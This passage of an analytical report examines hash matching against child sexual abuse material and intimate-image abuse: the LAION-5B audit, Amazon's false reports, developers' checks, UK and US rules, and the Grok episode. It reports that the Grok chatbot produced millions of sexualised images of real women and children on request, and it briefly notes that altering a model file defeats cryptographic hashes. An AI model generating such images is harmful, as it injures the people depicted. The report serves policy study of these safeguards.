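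To find unlisted images, the team also ran a Thorn classifier on images that PhotoDNA hadn't flagged and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Finally, it compared NCMEC's cryptographic hashes with the image hashes already in the dataset's metadata.

The audit identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The validated count is best read as a minimum, because the search could easily have missed an abusive image with an innocuous caption and a low unsafe score, unless the image resembled one the team had already found.

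The audit missed some CSAM because about 30% of the addresses that the team checked no longer worked. If dead links had led to CSAM as often as live ones, the true count would be about 43% higher (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Thiel expected a larger gap because websites are more likely to take down CSAM than other images. He guessed that the dataset held two to five times as much as the audit found. He told Hendrix that this was a gut feeling, but he was surely right about the direction. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 would have received many that an auditor could no longer see in late 2023.

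### What Re-LAION-5B removed

LAION withdrew the dataset when the Stanford report came out and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To clean it, LAION compared lists from C3P, the IWF and Stanford with hashes of the images that it had computed in early 2023 for an unrelated security purpose (LAION, 2024). Using the existing hashes let LAION check images whose links had since died, and nobody there had to open a suspicious link. But the hashes were cryptographic, so they could match only exact copies.

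| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| *Total that LAION removed* | | 2,236 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, more than the total of 2,236 links, presumably because some links matched more than one list. If so, at least 1,089 links matched only Stanford's hashes. LAION's search for exact copies using the two charities' lists, which hold more than 16 million hashes between them, therefore missed about half of the links. Some of the extra links may have led to suspected images that nobody had confirmed, but the gap still suggests that exact matching is a weak way to clean a collection of web images, because websites routinely resize and compress them.

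LAION interprets the result differently, calling 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners and arguing that this refutes claims of many thousands. It considers about 1,228 of those links very likely dead. The figure may well be an upper bound on working links among those that matched, but it can't be one on CSAM in the dataset, or even on copies of listed images, because LAION looked only for exact copies. A link that is dead now may also have worked when someone trained a model.

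Deleting only the 2,236 entries from the public dataset would also have let anyone with the old version compare it with the new one and obtain a list of addresses of CSAM, a problem Thiel had raised with Hendrix. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time to make the dangerous ones hard to pick out.

Most of the other deletions came from automatic filters. The standard version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries that had an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, using a threshold of 0.45 to remove most sexual content. LAION writes that it chose 0.95 because no confirmed match scored lower, but its log includes 92 samples from Thiel that did. LAION could remove those by their hashes, but the filter alone would have missed them.

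### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

According to Amazon's account of its work against CSAM in 2025, the company scanned billions of images, videos and other items from the public web before training, removed 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM and reported them all to NCMEC. People at Amazon later reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon retracted them. Amazon (2026) gave Senator Chuck Grassley the same figures in a letter of 22 April.

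Amazon had explained part of the problem in January, when a spokesperson said that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" when comparing the data with hashes of known CSAM (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, 2026). The company hasn't disclosed the hash algorithm, the threshold or the size of the list.

Amazon's hash matching worked quite well for cleaning training data. If "billions" meant at least two billion, Amazon discarded at most about one item in 1,800 by mistake, which should make little difference to a model. But the matching was a very poor way to report crimes, because only one report in 251 was correct. NCMEC said it could not act on the reports because they contained almost nothing about where the images had come from.

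A stricter threshold would have helped, but perhaps less than expected, because CSAM is so rare on the open web. Suppose Amazon had scanned two billion items with software that made one false match per 100,000 and still found all 4,376 confirmed images. It would have had 20,000 false matches, and only 18% of its reports would have been correct. Google's reviewers confirmed about 99% of hash matches, but those matches came from a service where people were sharing listed images. Anyone who scans the web for training data needs human review or a second automatic check before reporting anything.

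Amazon has since begun having people confirm detections before it reports them, and it now includes the web address and the file, according to an August 2026 update from NCMEC summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The 4,376 confirmed images are a minimum, because the software may have missed others.

The reports also misled the public about AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's form had a single box for "Generative AI", which Amazon ticked because it had found the images in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how a *New York Times* article in July 2025 cited 485,000 such reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and none of its reports involved an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn later learned that NCMEC did not find out about the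 false positives until six months after the article. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* still includes Amazon's 1.1 million reports in its total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, although it lists them separately.

### What other developers say about their data

Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan training data and have reported possible CSAM to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic also said they scan their training data. Anthropic had reported nothing from its data, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any CSAM.

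It is unclear how much these companies and others found. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports". But NCMEC counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. The official may have meant a handful compared with Amazon's million, or NCMEC may have classified more reports later.

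We can't calculate a rate from any of these figures, because the companies don't publish how many images they scanned, with which lists or at what threshold. A company that reports nothing may have very clean data or a very strict threshold. Outsiders could audit LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generators had the same problem to varying degrees. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that many more companies, including some of the largest, had asked for help with cleaning datasets over the previous year. The data scientist also said that anyone who collects enough of the internet will collect CSAM.

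### Whether removing listed images changes what a model can make

An image generator can combine concepts that never appear together in its training data. For example, a model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can generate an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on harmless pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to generate CSAM, even if its developer has removed every abusive image from the training data.

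According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the CSAM in LAION-5B did not necessarily cause a drastic change in what models could produce, beyond their ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity. The report nevertheless describes some influence as likely and raises the concern that repeated copies reinforce the images of particular victims. Thiel's group had previously studied AI-generated abuse imagery with Thorn. In the interview with Hendrix, Thiel put much of the blame on the decision to train early versions of Stable Diffusion on children and adult sexual activity together.

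The audit counted images but didn't retrain a model without them, so it didn't measure how large their influence was. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the listed images, and compare the results. Very few organisations could lawfully do this with CSAM, but researchers could use a harmless substitute. For example, they could delete every picture of a dog in sunglasses, keep other pictures of dogs and of sunglasses, and then prompt the trained model for a dog in sunglasses. They could also vary how many of the deleted pictures they put back. If a few thousand made little difference among billions, that would support the view that removing listed images barely affects a model's general abilities.

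Hash matching removed 2,236 links from LAION-5B, while the stricter filter removed about 176 million, nearly 79,000 times as many. A model must have learned about naked bodies mostly from the larger group. Removing sexual content in general, or pictures of children, is therefore the step that could plausibly limit what a model can make, and it requires a classifier rather than a hash list.

Even that may not last if the developer publishes the model's weights. Thiel described communities that continue training Stable Diffusion on pictures they choose, mostly to make it better at generating explicit content, and estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on version 1.5. Cleaning LAION-5B did not change those models. Shortly after the audit, Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models rather than the dataset, but that he knew of no platform that had removed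 them.

Removing listed images is still worth doing because it keeps developers from storing and copying records of a child's abuse, and it prevents the model from memorising those images. The second benefit may be modest for LAION-5B if the eight copies in Stanford's example are typical. Most of the images that Stable Diffusion was shown to have memorised had at least 100 near-duplicates.

### Why intimate images of adults are harder to remove

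Stanford's count of CSAM excludes adult NCII, which Thiel said was also common in LAION-5B. He gave the example of a nude mirror selfie that the person in it probably never wanted anyone to distribute. A selfie that a woman posted herself can look exactly like one posted by a former partner, so neither a person nor a classifier that detects nudity can reliably determine from the picture whether she consented.

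Reviewers also couldn't remove false matches to StopNCII hashes the way Amazon's reviewers did with CSAM, because they would have no original to compare with a picture of a nude adult. But a developer could discard every match, so unverified hashes are less of a problem in a training data audit than in a check on users' uploads.

The greater difficulty is that most relevant images are probably not on the list. A woman whose former partner filmed her secretly may not know the recording exists, let alone have the copy StopNCII requires. Pornography sites can contain such recordings alongside consensual ones, and a developer who scrapes the sites gets both. Even a still from a listed video wouldn't match unless the victim had added that still separately.

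Because StopNCII's list is growing so quickly, a developer would also have to check its data again before each new training run.

A complete hash list would protect the people in the listed images from having those images used for training. It wouldn't prevent sexual deepfakes of them, because a model can combine an ordinary photograph of one of them with what it learned from consensual pornography.

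None of the developers discussed here is known to check training data against StopNCII's hashes, though some could be doing so without having announced it. The statements that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic gave Bloomberg concern CSAM, as do the accounts from Amazon and LAION. Meta already uses StopNCII's hashes on its social networks, so it would be well placed to start checking training data against them.

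## Hash checks in image generators now in service, and the rules on them

In December 2024, OpenAI answered a letter about NCII from US senators Jeanne Shaheen and Rick Scott. Park (2024), the company's head of US and Canadian policy, told them that OpenAI checks all image uploads across its products against the hash list of Take It Down, NCMEC's service for people pictured when they were under 18. Some customers are exempt because they meet requirements that Park calls stringent but doesn't describe.

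This filter does little for adults. If a woman added a nude photograph of herself to StopNCII's list at the age of 30 and her former boyfriend later uploaded it, a check against Take It Down's list wouldn't match it. Park doesn't mention StopNCII. For adults, OpenAI relied on classifiers and on training its models to refuse erotic requests. When it released its video generator, Sora, it also let only a small group of users upload pictures of real people.

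### OpenAI's checks, from upload to finished picture

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes matching against hashes from two other sources, CSAM that the company's child safety team has flagged and a library that Thorn maintains. A Thorn classifier looks for CSAM that isn't on a hash list. These checks cover uploads to ChatGPT for any purpose. Some users, for example, have uploaded CSAM and asked for a detailed written description of it. OpenAI bans users who upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC.

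The 2025 post doesn't mention Take It Down, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses that list. The post describes human review only for material that a classifier has flagged, so it is also unclear whether anyone checks a hash match before OpenAI bans the user. Banning without a check may be acceptable for matches to Thorn's vetted library, but it would be harder to defend for matches to Take It Down's hashes, which nobody appears to review.

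According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model reads each request for a picture and refuses it if it breaks the rules. If the request passes, a classifier that OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model examines the text and any uploaded pictures together, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The system card doesn't mention hashes at any of these steps. OpenAI may still compare uploads with its lists earlier, when a file first arrives in ChatGPT, as the 2025 post suggests. But neither document indicates that there is a hash check on outputs.

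Checking the photo and the request together is also the only one of these checks suited to detecting nudification. A holiday photo is harmless, and "remove the jacket" is usually a harmless request, so the system has to detect when the two together would produce a nude of a real person.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. In the sexual category, most attempts ended with a blocked picture, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The previous version let through 2.07%. The published percentages all fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one failure for the new model and four for the old one. With one failure in 193, the true rate for such prompts could be nearly 3%, and OpenAI acknowledges that the difference between the versions isn't statistically significant.

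OpenAI counts compromising pictures of real people in a catch-all category with religious satire and other subjects, so its sexual category doesn't measure deepfakes either. In the catch-all category, 1.64% of the prompts got through.

In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI suggests that developers building apps on its models consider perceptual hash matching if their product handles pictures or videos. It recommends PhotoDNA and PDQ, among others, and points out that developers also need a list of hashes, because the software can't find anything without hashes to compare against.

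All the lists that OpenAI recommends there concern children. One of them, from NCMEC, holds hashes of AI-generated CSAM. It can stop people from reusing a known synthetic image, for example as the starting point for another. OpenAI also warns developers not to treat its free moderation tool as a substitute, because the tool's category for sexual content about minors covers only text.

### Runway and the companies that report to Thorn

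Runway, which makes video and image generators, applies hash matching, classifiers and language models to its training data, and uses hashes to compare everything users provide with databases of known CSAM (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*). It also runs a classifier on the same uploads to find CSAM that isn't in those databases, and uses other classifiers to find attempts to create CSAM. McDowell doesn't describe comparing generated images with a hash list.

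Runway also tries to keep sexual content involving adults out of its training data. A CSAM list doesn't cover that content, so the classifiers and language models must be filtering it.

Eleven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI, have signed child safety principles that Thorn helped write. Thorn (2025) summarises progress reports from three smaller signatories and says it didn't verify their figures.

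Civitai, a website where people share image models and the pictures made with them, keeps its own hash database of images it has removed. By January 2025 it had also begun using machine learning models to look for minors and explicit content in generated pictures. Thorn still wanted it to expand its use of verified CSAM lists. A site that matches only against its own past removals must first find each abusive image by other means, even if NCMEC's analysts confirmed it years ago.

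Invoke, which makes image-generation software, concentrated on monitoring prompts. Thorn noted that Invoke had yet to introduce CSAM detection for inputs or a comprehensive review of outputs. The third company, Metaphysic, licensed its data from film studios with the consent of the people shown, and only its employees could use its models. Because Metaphysic had so few data sources and users, a hash list would have produced far fewer matches there.

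| Developer | Training data | Uploads | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Classifiers; CSAM removal by an unstated method | Hashes and classifiers | Classifier |
| Runway | Hashes and classifiers | Hashes and classifiers | Classifiers for attempts to create CSAM; stage not stated |
| Civitai, January 2025 | Not stated | Its own hash list, filters and human review | Classifiers |
| Invoke, January 2025 | Not stated | Prompt monitoring, no CSAM detection | No comprehensive review |

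The entries for Civitai and Invoke are almost two years old, and both may have added checks since.

None of the four describes a hash check on outputs, which is a reasonable choice for a generator that doesn't allow nudity. A good classifier would block copies of listed nudes along with new ones, so the hash check would help only when the classifier missed a copy. A hash check would add more on a generator that permits adult content, because the classifier would let through nudes that look consensual.

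Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported 3,252 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2024, and Runway made 516 reports in 2025. Neither company separates hash matches from classifier detections or gives a count of false matches, so outsiders can't tell from these figures how well the lists work or how often they caught something that a classifier would have missed.

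### Lists of abusive model files

Civitai and Invoke also use hashes to block models. An image model fine-tuned to produce CSAM is a file, so a site that removes it can keep its hash and block the same file later. Civitai keeps its own database of these hashes, and Invoke told Thorn that it uses a hash list from Thorn.

Checking model files is the only use of a hash list that can prevent new images, which no list could contain. A match on a model file stops everything people would have made with that model on the site, rather than the single picture that an image match stops.

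The weakness is that a model file is easy to change. Thorn doesn't specify the type of hash, but it is presumably cryptographic, because perceptual hashes like PDQ and PhotoDNA work only on pictures. If so, an offender could avoid a match by rounding the weights, merging the model with another one, or editing the descriptive text stored in the file. The model would behave almost as before but have a completely different hash. A perceptual equivalent for models would have to compare what they do or how their weights are arranged.

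Someone also has to find an abusive model before its hash can go on a list. By January 2025, Civitai had hosted and then removed 183 models optimised for CSAM. It had earlier reported preventing more than 400 attempts to upload such models, but did not say how many it caught by hash. Thorn was still asking it to assess new models before hosting them. Removing a model also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers.

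### What Ofcom's code asks for

Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's code of practice under the UK's Online Safety Act has recommended hash matching for intimate images of adults, in a measure called ICU C14. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum*, a company that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as having met the corresponding duties. It can choose another method, but must show that it is equally effective.

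In the text that Ofcom laid before Parliament in June, the measure applies to services where users can generate, upload or share pictures or videos. The service must also be at high risk of intimate image abuse and meet at least one of these conditions:

- its main purpose is to host or spread pornography
- it has more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- it stores and shares files.

The measure applies to large services even at medium risk. Each provider assesses its own risk, so one that rates it too low could wrongly conclude that the measure doesn't apply.

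The measure covers only content that users communicate publicly. The code also defines intimate image abuse by the offences of sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent. A fake nude that its maker never shows to anyone therefore falls outside the measure.

The provider should check new material before other users can see it, or as soon as practicable afterwards, and check existing material within a reasonable time. It should use perceptual hashes where it can. For videos, cryptographic hashes are enough if the list has no perceptual ones, which fits StopNCII's use of MD5. The list should cover a significant number of original images, and the provider should keep it secure and up to date. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom says the aim is a database at least as good as StopNCII's.

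#### The review of a first match

When a picture matches an unverified hash for the first time, Ofcom wants the provider to treat the match only as a reason for suspicion and review the picture. The provider may automatically remove pictures that later match the same hash if it has enough confidence in its system.

This rule is better suited to catching bad entries than false matches. Suppose a hash's first match is correct, and a reviewer confirms that the picture is intimate. If a stranger's portrait later falls within the threshold of the same hash by accident, the software could remove it without anyone looking at it, because a reviewer has already checked that hash.

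The review also has to start again whenever the provider changes its software's configuration. A hash that passed review at a distance of 20 bits needs another review if the provider loosens the threshold to 31. This is reasonable because a looser threshold brings in different pictures, but it also makes experimenting with thresholds more work.

#### Precision and recall

Ofcom asks for an appropriate balance between precision and recall but sets no figure for either. The provider should consider how common intimate image abuse is on its service, what share of its matches are false, and how well it identifies the false ones. It should keep a written record of its reasoning and review the balance at least every six months.

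Six months is a sensible interval between reviews because StopNCII's list would grow by about 41% in that time at its recent pace. The expected number of false matches would grow with it.

In its guidance on human review, Ofcom accepts that other technology, which could include a nudity classifier, can do some of the checking. Fewer reviews may be appropriate where a review would delay removing a harmful picture and the provider has good reason to trust its matches. Ofcom also asks providers to look for missed copies by sampling pictures that the software didn't flag, such as those users reported.

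### A generator inside a social network and a private one

The words "generated, uploaded or shared" in the measure apply only to user-generated content that other people can encounter, so whether the measure covers an AI image generator depends on whether its images can reach other people.

A user of a large social network might use a private chat with its built-in generator to make a fake nude of a colleague. ICU C14 doesn't cover that picture because it isn't public. If the user posts it, the measure applies, because Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) treats AI-generated content that users share like any other post. The network would then compare the fake with its hash list, but would almost certainly find no match because the picture is new.

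It is less clear whether the measure applies when the generator has its own account and posts the picture in a public thread at the user's request. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, argues that content from accounts the provider controls isn't user-generated, whether a chatbot or a person runs them. On that reading, the measure would apply only once a user reshared the picture. One could reply that the user made the picture by writing the request and the account only delivered it. Ofcom's investigation of X, which followed reports of sexual deepfakes from the Grok account there, may clarify the network's duties, but had produced no findings by mid-October.

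The measure doesn't cover a private standalone generator. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. If it can generate pornography, its provider has to check users' ages, but this duty doesn't require hash matching. Ofcom concluded that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok.

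Adding a public gallery would let users see each other's pictures, so ICU C14 could then apply to the gallery if the service met the conditions on risk and size. ICU C14 would still not cover pictures that users never published. A chatbot can also come under the Act by offering web search, but the matching measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) covers only large general search services.

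So the measure applies to a generator's pictures mainly when someone publishes them, as with any other image. It creates no general duty to check uploads or outputs against StopNCII's list, although a social network could choose to run its check at either point.

Parliament has passed legislation that, according to the law firm Wiggin, lets ministers make further regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit certain offences. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use such powers. Regulations could require a hash check in private generators, but requiring classifiers would address far more of the illegal images.

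### Misuse of an unverified list

While ICU C14 was still a proposal, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group objected that it relied on unverified hashes. *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025), the group's briefing, warns that the database for intimate images doesn't verify what people submit, which creates a high risk of abuse. The briefing gives no examples of such abuse.

The code deals quite well with harmless pictures on the list, such as a politician's press photograph. At the first match, a reviewer would see that the photograph isn't intimate, and the platform should then take reasonable steps to have the hash removed.

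Ofcom treats the review of an uploaded picture as grounds for removing a listed hash only if the provider reasonably believes that the picture's perceptual hash is identical to the listed one. If the hashes are merely similar, a harmless picture may have matched a real nude by accident, and removing the hash could leave the victim unprotected.

The code is much weaker against someone who submits a sexual image that was published with consent. For example, if a woman sells nude photographs of herself, a hostile former partner could buy some and add them to the list by pretending to be her. A reviewer can't tell from the image that she chose to publish it, so the review would appear to confirm the hash, and the platform could remove further copies automatically.

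She could complain, since the code's safeguards include complaints and appeals. Ofcom also tells providers to consider how a mistaken decision would affect the user, including through lost income from subscriptions or advertising. But she might have to prove her consent separately to every platform that uses the list. Her case also involves the kind of site the measure targets, since it covers high-risk pornography services of any size.

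A generator that only refused matching uploads would do her much less harm, because she would be unable to edit her own photograph there but would keep the account she earns her living from. The objection therefore applies more strongly to automatic bans and removals than to hash matching itself.

### Enforcement so far

Ofcom began its enforcement programme on 9 September, three weeks before the measure took effect, focusing on adult sites and messaging services. The measure covers only public content, which would exclude private conversations on messaging services, so it can probably do more on adult sites.

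By 26 October, Ofcom had approached 25 services it considers high risk, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several were adopting StopNCII's system, and several had instead blocked visitors from the UK, which leaves the pictures online for everyone else. Ofcom had also opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it decided not to name, and neither investigation had concluded.

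A company that breaks its duties can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Some evidence suggests that pressure works without a fine. In an earlier programme on CSAM, Ofcom raised serious concerns with two file-sharing services, 1Fichier.com and Gofile.io, and both then introduced perceptual hash matching.

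Ofcom's next set of measures goes beyond hash lists. The drafts it submitted to the government on 16 November include a new code on proactive technology for "unknown content", according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). For images, this presumably means classifiers. The code covers services where users share content with each other, so it would not apply to a private generator either.

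### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

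The Act doesn't require platforms to use StopNCII or any other shared list. A platform that received a request could hash the reported image and search its own service for copies. Because the Act refers to identical copies, a cryptographic hash might be enough, even though it would miss resized copies.

The removal duty covers services that mainly provide a forum for user content and sites that regularly publish NCII. A social network with a built-in generator has to remove a fake that someone posted there, and a generator with a public gallery might have to do the same. A generator that shows each picture only to the person who requested it isn't such a forum, and it has published nothing for the victim to report. The Act can punish someone for posting a fake nude, but it doesn't require the company whose tool they used to check the upload or the result.

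The UK has adopted the same 48-hour deadline in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), companies must also prevent people from uploading the removed image again, and some form of matching is the obvious way to do this. After a victim reports a deepfake, this duty would continue to protect against copies of it, but not against new versions. Ofcom plans to consult on the details by the end of the year.

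## Surveys and case reports on how sexual deepfakes are made and spread

Blocking copies of a reported deepfake helps only people who know that the fake exists. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL runs for adults in the UK, took 63 reports of shared synthetic sexual images in 2025, five more than in 2024 and 1.4% of its 4,390 direct contacts by phone or email. Mortimer, in *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, doubts that the number reflects the real scale. People often make such images to win approval from their peers, so victims may never learn of them.

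### What helplines and surveys count

Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, takes reports from under-18s in the UK about sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 it has let children say whether they think an image is faked. The table combines figures from the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) and *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*, and from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

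| IWF count | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in which a child believed an image was faked | 397 of 1,894 | 420 |
| The same, among reports that analysts confirmed as CSAM | 221 of 1,175 | 268 |
| AI-generated still images that analysts confirmed as CSAM | 4,512 | 6,310 |

About a fifth of the children who used Report Remove in 2025 believed that someone had faked an image of them, whether with AI or ordinary photo editing. In the first half of 2026, such reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but their share of all reports may have grown by less, because reports of sexual blackmail also reached a record.

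Report Remove has a specific option for faked images, while the Helpline records them only if clients mention them. The people who use these services also aren't a random sample of the population. The gap between 21% of children and 1.4% of adults therefore doesn't mean that children are 15 times as likely to be victims.

The third row counts images rather than victims. One offender can post hundreds of images, some may show children who don't exist, and the total also depends on where analysts look. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) stresses that AI material is still a small part of the abuse imagery its analysts handle.

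Surveys can reach people who never contact a helpline. In a UK Safer Internet Centre survey cited by the IWF, 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others. This figure counts witnesses, and a whole class may have seen the same incident. Police records are likely to miss many cases. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, from the UK's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), reports that only 4% of people who told the Helpline about their abuse had also told the police.

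### The photos people start from

None of these counts covers the source photos, so the evidence on them comes from individual cases. The IWF describes two young people who reported fake sexual videos of themselves. Each video began with what looked like a normal mirror selfie of the young person fully clothed. British police found that Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in 2024, had turned everyday photographs of real children into abuse images and sold them.

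Other offenders start from images that are already on hash lists. The IWF has followed the case of a woman it calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Someone photographed her abuse between the ages of three and eight and circulated the pictures, and offenders have since trained downloadable add-on models on them to make new ones. An upload check could match many of the originals, but it would not flag the mirror selfies.

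Schools are a common setting for sexual deepfakes, and the source image in these cases is usually an ordinary photo. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or circulating the images. In South Korea, Telegram groups targeted more than 200 schools and universities in 2024, and teenagers made up over 80% of those arrested.

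### Grok in January 2026

The largest documented case involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter a picture, and the account posts the result publicly. According to The Independent, a feature for altering real photos launched on 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

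Users asked Grok to alter real photos of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or moving their bodies into sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users of X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a child's "before-school selfie" that someone had Grok alter to show her in a bikini.

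In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

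The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, got a higher figure. It took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about three million sexualised images. CCDH counted men and children too, which explains part of the difference. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, and from these it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

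These figures count sexualized images, whether or not they were NCII. CCDH included people in swimwear or underwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves. Even if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

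#### What X and the regulators did

X restricted image generation by the account to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), and the number of images fell considerably. On 14 January it added technical limits and announced that nobody could prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" any longer. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private when the article appeared on 22 January.

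Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into sexual deepfakes made with Grok. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) reports that governments imposed bans, notably in Malaysia, and lifted some of them after the company introduced safety measures. In the UK, Ofcom (2026) began a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It welcomed the new limits but kept the investigation open. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, started a separate investigation.

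On 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the company's duties on illegal content and complaints. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke those duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before any final decision.

#### What a hash check would have changed

A hash check would have stopped very few of the first images, because the known source photos were ordinary ones that no list contains and each generated image was new. Checking uploads would have caught users who started from listed CSAM, but nobody has established how many did. The account posted its results publicly, so victims could not hash an image before it was online.

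Hashes would have been more useful for removing images that had already been posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X deleted a post, the image remained available at its own web address. X could have hashed every image it removed and searched its storage for other copies.

A shared list would soon have run into practical limits for adults. The estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women are nearly as many as the two million hashes added to StopNCII's list in its first four years. Each woman would have had to find her picture, save it and submit it. Some of the pictures might not have qualified for the list, because a woman in a one-piece bathing suit may not count as semi-nude. The Helpline had a similar problem in 2025 with 39 reports of images that were intimate in the victim's culture but not under UK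 law, such as a picture of a woman without her usual hijab.

### Models on a user's own computer

A company can check an upload because the picture passes through its servers. Someone who downloads an open model runs it on their own computer, so neither the source photo nor the result reaches a service that could compare it with a list of hashes. The model's developer could include a hash check in the software, but the user could remove it. Giving the list to every user would also let offenders test which of their pictures are on it.

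The IWF says offenders who generate CSAM prefer open models, because these work offline and nobody moderates the prompts. On dark web forums, its analysts saw users advise each other against cloud services such as Grok, which might keep records and lead the police to them. In January, however, one offender shared 16 images that he claimed to have made with Grok. Three were criminal under UK law, but the IWF couldn't verify where the images came from.

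So the lists are least usable where they would find the most matches. A forum that the IWF examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, including some that imitated identified abuse victims. Many of the pictures used to train those models are presumably on the IWF's list, but nobody checks what an offender trains on at home. Grok could have checked every upload, but the many people who turned to it seem to have uploaded mostly photos that no list would contain.

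A hosted service's checks may still deter some offenders, as the advice to avoid Grok suggests. But those offenders fear being identified, and a company can create that fear with account records and classifiers as well as with hashes. The IWF cites an estimate that open models are only several months behind commercial ones, so an offender who stays offline gives up little in quality.

### What is known about StopNCII's effect

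Once someone posts a deepfake, StopNCII can help limit its spread, but it is hard to tell by how much. In *The Future of NCII Prevention in a Changing Global Landscape*, the charity SWGfL describes hash matching as having "proven impact" and cites thousands of victims supported and 111 partner organisations worldwide. Those figures measure the size of the service, but the article doesn't report how many uploads platforms blocked or how many images they removed.

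Ofcom says the evidence suggests that hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent. The laboratory tests support this for copies that have not been cropped or framed. However, detecting a copy on one platform may not reduce the number of people who see it, because the person who posted it can post it on another.

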